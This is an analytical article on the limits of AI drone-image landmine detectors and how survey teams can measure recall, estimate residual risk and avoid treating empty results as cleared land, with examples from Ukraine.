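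A great deal of land is released without a search of the ground. Mine Action Review's *Clearing Cluster Munition Remnants 2026* (2026) reports that in 2025, of the land listed as contaminated by cluster munitions, Ukraine released 98.4 square kilometres through non-technical survey (87% of the total released), 11.0 through technical survey and 4.2 through clearance. These figures do not show how often drone images contributed to the decisions.

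### When the detector reports nothing

Suppose that a field has a 10% chance of holding three visible mines and a 90% chance of holding none. A drone photographs the whole field, and the detector reports nothing. If *p* is the chance of mines before the flight and *m* is the chance that the detector misses all of them, the chance that the field is mined is now

p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

If the detector misses each mine independently, *m* is (1 − recall)³. At a recall of 0.85, *m* is 0.0034, and the chance that the field is mined falls from 10% to about 0.04%. At a recall of 0.40, *m* is 0.216, and the chance falls only to 2.3%.

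Among 10,000 such fields, 1,000 hold mines. The detector with a recall of 0.85 would report nothing in about 3 of those 1,000, and the one with a recall of 0.40 would report nothing in 216. These could be the same detector on its training terrain and on unfamiliar terrain. A team that relied on the recall from the training terrain would then expect to overlook 3 minefields but would overlook 216.

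The calculation ignores false alarms. If they were equally common in mined and unmined fields, they would make an empty result rarer in both by the same factor, so the answer would not change.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption, because mines in one field share grass and light. Suppose that the recall of 0.85 is an average of 0.95 in four-fifths of fields and 0.45 in the rest. The chance of missing all three mines is then 0.8 × 0.05³ + 0.2 × 0.55³, or 3.3%, about ten times the chance under independence. If the recall of 0.40 is an average of 0.70 in half the fields and 0.10 in the other half, the chance rises from 22% to 38%. In the extreme case, the detector finds either all three mines or none, so the chance of missing all three is the same as the chance of missing one.

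| How misses occur | Chance of mines after an empty result, average recall 0.85 | The same, average recall 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.04% | 2.3% |
| Recall varies from field to field | 0.37% | 4.0% |
| The detector finds all three mines or none | 1.6% | 6.3% |

Domain shift can therefore do damage twice, by lowering average recall and by making the detector fail across a whole field.

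These figures apply only to visible mines. Suppose the 10% consists of a 5% chance of three visible mines and a 5% chance of mines completely hidden by soil or plants. With a recall of 0.85 and independent misses, an empty result lowers the total chance of mines from 10% to 5.3%. A perfect detector would also leave it at 5.3%, because better recall doesn't help find mines that the camera cannot see.

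The remaining risk also depends on how likely mines were before the detector was used. If an accident or an old minefield map suggests a 50% chance that three visible mines are present, finding none with a detector whose recall is 0.40 lowers that chance only to 18%. Survey teams rarely have such a starting estimate, and most would find it hard to defend one. The company EODynamics and Matthew Hartung won a 2025 award from GICHD for a proposal to estimate the remaining risk from military records, community reports and past accidents. GICHD's summary cites a feasibility assessment but no field test.

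### Lowering the threshold

The easiest safeguard is to lower the confidence threshold. If this raises recall from 0.40 to 0.60, the 2.3% in the first calculation falls to 0.7%, but there are also more boxes to review. At five seconds a box, three false alarms per hectare over 100 hectares take 25 minutes to check, and 60 per hectare take more than eight hours. That is still much less time than the weeks needed for technical survey.

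Lowering the threshold also produces more boxes around stones, and a reviewer who has dismissed thousands of stones may dismiss a mine too. The team can limit the number of boxes by lowering the threshold only where mines are more likely, for example around confirmed mines and along old trenches. Lowering the threshold cannot recover a mine for which the detector produces no box at all.

### Searching photographs without boxes

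To find mines the detector missed, somebody has to look at photographs in which it found nothing. At a flight height of 10 metres, one hectare fills about 3,300 image tiles. A person who spends two seconds on each tile needs nearly two hours per hectare, or more than 180 hours for 100 hectares.

Checking a random tenth of the tiles takes a tenth of the time of checking them all. If the detector missed 20 visible mines in a hectare, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If it missed three, the chance is 27%. A sample can therefore show that the detector is failing badly on this ground, but not that a field is free of mines.

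A full search by eye on part of the site is more informative, provided that the person has not seen the detector's boxes. Suppose that the detector finds 30 mines, the person finds 40, and 24 of these are the same mines. The detector found 24 of the person's 40, so its recall is about 60%. The estimated number of visible mines is

detector's finds × person's finds / finds in common = 30 × 40 / 24 = 50

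The two searches together found 46 mines, so about four remain. Biologists use the same method to count animals they catch, mark and release. It gives a rough estimate of the detector's recall on live ground before clearance, which a seeded plot cannot do. But it assumes the two searches miss mines independently. Long grass makes mines hard to see in both, so more than four probably remain and the detector's recall is probably lower than estimated.

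### Uncertainty estimates

Another safeguard is to have the software report when its own answer is unreliable. One technique uses *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training. In *Monte Carlo dropout*, the software leaves dropout on afterwards and processes the same image many times, with different parts switched off each time. If the scores vary widely, the model has probably not learned enough about that kind of image. A common measure of the disagreement is

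disagreement = H(mean score) − mean of H(score)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). H is 0 for a score of 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 at a score of 0.5. Here are three invented examples, with four passes each:

| Image | Scores for "mine" | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Clean mine on gravel | 0.95, 0.93, 0.96, 0.94 | 0.002 |
| Muddy object, half covered | 0.90, 0.20, 0.70, 0.30 | 0.26 |
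| Mine in dark grass | 0.02, 0.03, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.002 |

The software would flag the muddy object for review but not the mine in dark grass, because every pass gives the same wrong answer with high confidence.

Lekhak and colleagues describe an earlier study in which their group applied this technique to surface ordnance. The group fine-tuned ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and used its uncertainty to flag unreliable predictions on noisy, ambiguous and deliberately misleading images. The images came from a simulated, controlled dataset, and the group acknowledges that it is still unresolved how robust the method is on real, unfamiliar ground. The model also classified images rather than searching a landscape. If a detector estimates uncertainty only for the boxes it draws, a mine it misses gets no estimate, so the software would have to assess every tile.

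### Flagging unfamiliar ground

Software can also flag tiles that have no close match among the training images. The team can hold back some images from the training flights and set how close a match must be so that the software flags 5% of the tiles in those images. If the software flags 40% of the tiles from a survey, much of the site is unlike the training terrain, and somebody should search the flagged tiles by eye.

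An unflagged tile isn't necessarily safe to leave to the detector, because image distance does not reliably predict recall. The flags are more useful for finding where the team should distrust an empty result than where it can rely on one.

Patches obscured by tall plants, blur or deep shadow also need flags, as do gaps between photographs. The survey map should show all these patches as unsearched, because readers could otherwise mistake a blank patch for one that the detector searched without finding anything.

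### Comparing clearance finds with the old images

Suppose a field holds 100 visible mines and the detector finds 40. If a disposal team visits only those 40 spots and finds a mine at each, its records will show 40 correct detections and no errors, with no trace of the other 60 mines. Checking only the detections measures precision but not recall, so a team could do this for years without noticing that recall had fallen sharply.

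To measure recall, the team has to compare the old photographs with everything that deminers later remove:

1. Keep the original photographs, the model version, the threshold and all the boxes, including those below the threshold.
2. Have deminers record the position, type and depth of every item, and photograph it before they disturb it.
3. Find each position in the old images, and have somebody who has not seen the detector's output judge whether the item was visible.
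4. Divide the number of detected items by the number of visible ones.

Suppose deminers remove 80 mines, 50 of which were visible on the day of the flight, and the detector found 20, all of them visible. Its recall is 40% for the visible mines and 25% for all the mines. A mine may have moved since the flight, and an error of a metre in its recorded position can make it hard to find in the image. The team should count these doubtful cases separately.

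Even when the records are perfect, the choice of fields can distort measured recall. Deminers usually go first to the places with the most evidence of mines, which now includes the detector's own output. If the detector found 40 of 50 visible mines in one group of fields and none of 25 in another, clearing only the first group would make recall appear to be 80%, although it is 53% over both. The remedy is to send technical survey teams to a random sample of the suspected areas where the detector found nothing. This is expensive, but without it the team never learns about the detector's worst failures.

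Some of the records needed for such a comparison may already exist. Kyaw Lin Htut reports that Norwegian People's Aid had removed nearly 1,300 mines and more than 2,100 other items of ordnance in Ukraine by the end of March 2026. His study doesn't compare these finds with the earlier drone images. Doing so would be the most useful next step for anyone with access to both.

### Warning signs between clearances

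Until clearance results arrive, the team can track how many boxes the detector produces per hectare, what share of them reviewers confirm and how many tiles the software flags as unfamiliar. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to investigate the cause. For example, fewer boxes per hectare may mean that there are fewer mines or that the detector no longer recognises them.

A small daily check gives a clearer signal. Before each survey flight, the team lays five inert mines on safe ground beside the site and flies over them. If the detector misses two or more, the team stops and looks for the reason. If misses are independent, the team will stop on 91% of days with a detector whose recall is 0.40, and on 16% of days with one whose recall is 0.85. Stopping a good detector wastes some time but harms nobody. The mines should vary in type and position, and some should lie in grass as tall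 as the grass on the suspected land.

### Retraining without losing track

Photographs of mines that the detector missed and clearance found are excellent for retraining, because they show what the detector could not recognise on this ground. The team should check each photograph for other unlabelled mines before adding the whole photograph to the training set. It should also reserve some of the cleared fields for testing, or it will have no local images left to test whether retraining helped.

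New Atlas' *AI-powered drones make mine clearing faster and safer* describes the British Army's Essex trial, part of Project GARA (Ground Area Reconnaissance and Assurance). Engineers flew quadcopters with optical and thermal cameras and magnetometers, and sent the data to remote operators. An operator who notices a new threat on the screen can upload the image to update the AI model quickly. This could shorten the time a new type of mine goes undetected, but it works only for objects that somebody notices. As with reviewing boxes, operators will miss objects in images where the AI marked nothing unless they search those images too. A few pictures of one new object can also make a model worse at finding others.

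After each retraining, the team has to retest the detector on all the mine types and kinds of ground it will be used for, because a new version can find more mines in total and still miss some that the old one found. Suppose the old version found 51 of 60 test mines and the new one finds 54. The new version may have found eight that the old one missed, but missed five that the old one found. If all five are PMA-2s in short grass, the team may prefer to run both versions.

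To keep the test independent, the organiser should move the mines between tests and replace the plot from time to time. Even a rapid update can go through a quick test on a few dozen mines, and the older version can stay in use until the new one passes.

An improved detector can also search old photographs again without another flight. When snow kept Norwegian People's Aid's survey teams from flying in January and February 2025, they ran SpotlightAI on a backlog of earlier surveys. New detections in old images can lead a team to reopen an area it had considered free of mines, which is another reason to keep the photographs.

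### What the field programmes have measured

The HALO Trust trains AI on high-resolution drone images of contaminated land in Ukraine. The Straits Times reports an accuracy of about 70% but does not define the measure, so it is unclear how much an image with no detections lowers the chance that mines are present. If the figure is recall, the share of visible mines that the AI finds, and each miss is independent, then an image with no detections would lower a 10% chance of three visible mines to 0.3%. If it is precision, the share of detections that are real mines, it can't be used to interpret an image with no detections. It is unlikely to be the share of image tiles classified correctly, because a model that never reports a mine would be right on more than 99% of them.

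Norwegian People's Aid has published much more detail, although some of the best-known figures came earlier, from Safe Pro, the company that sells SpotlightAI. Euromaidan Press' *AI-powered drones deliver 800% productivity surge in Ukraine demining surveys* (2025) reports the results that Safe Pro announced in November 2025 from an 18-month field study. Kyaw Lin Htut's paper, which followed in 2026, includes the six-week comparison of two survey teams. The two sets of results look very different:

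| Measure | Safe Pro's announcement | Six-week comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | More than 800% higher | 108% more confirmed hazardous area per person-hour |
| Survey speed | 300% faster | 27% less assigned land covered per person-hour |
| Hazardous items per hectare | 550% more | 84% more |

The last two figures in the right-hand column follow from the study's totals. The team with SpotlightAI covered 80 hectares in 326 person-hours and recorded 31 items in disposal callouts. The other team covered 109 hectares in 323.5 person-hours and recorded 23. Kyaw Lin Htut concludes that the software does not appear to make survey faster.

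The two sources cover different periods and may define their measures differently, so the second does not disprove the first. But the announced gains are a poor basis for planning a survey. The six-week figures are also weak evidence, because the two teams surveyed different villages.

Over a longer period, Norwegian People's Aid used SpotlightAI on 13.4% of its survey sites, and these sites accounted for 76.4% of the confirmed hazardous area. Kyaw Lin Htut calls this share disproportionate, but teams may well have chosen to use the software where they already had signs of contamination. He also warns of double counting, because clearance teams sometimes photographed hazardous areas that survey teams had already processed. In September 2024, the software's records included more confirmed hazardous area than all of the organisation's surveys had found that month.

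None of these figures measures recall. A team can outline twice as much hazardous land per hour and still leave most of the mines outside its outlines. The GARA trial has produced no public detection rate, and New Atlas reports that the technical details are classified.

### Whether to use a detector that misses mines

People often farm or cross suspected land long before a clearance team can reach it. HALO's worldwide workforce fell from about 11,500 to 7,500 in less than 18 months, according to UNMAS. State-run Demine Ukraine reports that more than 132,000 square kilometres remain contaminated. If nobody would otherwise search the land, a detector with a recall of 40% can be well worth using, because every mine it finds is a gain.

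A detector might find more mines than a slower search with higher recall. Suppose that 100 visible mines are spread evenly over a district. If people searching photographs by eye had time to cover a quarter of the district, with a recall of 80%, they would find 20 mines. A detector that covered the whole district in the same time, with a recall of 40%, would find 40. Detectors may not have this advantage in practice, since the Norwegian study found no increase in speed.

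In the same example, the search by eye leaves three-quarters of the district plainly unsearched, but the detector's search makes the whole district look searched while 60 visible mines remain in it. If a farmer then starts ploughing because the map shows nothing on his field, or an authority cancels the land, the detector may cause accidents.

Commercial pressure makes that mistake more likely. At the April 2026 directors' meeting, the company Subsphere ran a session on marketing that hides the technical limits of AI in mine action. At the same meeting, the Libyan Mine Action Centre raised a related concern about how an authority can adopt AI in its national standards while remaining accountable to communities. If land turns out to be mined after its release, the authority must be able to establish which images, model and threshold it relied on, and who approved the release.

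The present evidence supports using detectors to add hazardous land to the map, but gives little support for using them to remove any. Teams may discover a wrong removal only through an accident, whereas a wrong addition wastes survey time, which they can measure and correct. An authority could allow removals on a particular kind of ground, such as bare soil, once tests there have shown high recall and technical survey of a random sample has found no mines in areas where the detector reported nothing. It would still need other evidence that no mines are buried there.

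Residents need a version of the map that is hard to misread. It can show the hazardous areas in red and the suspected land around them in hatching. The hatched land can carry the words "not cleared" in the local language, even where the drone has photographed all of it.
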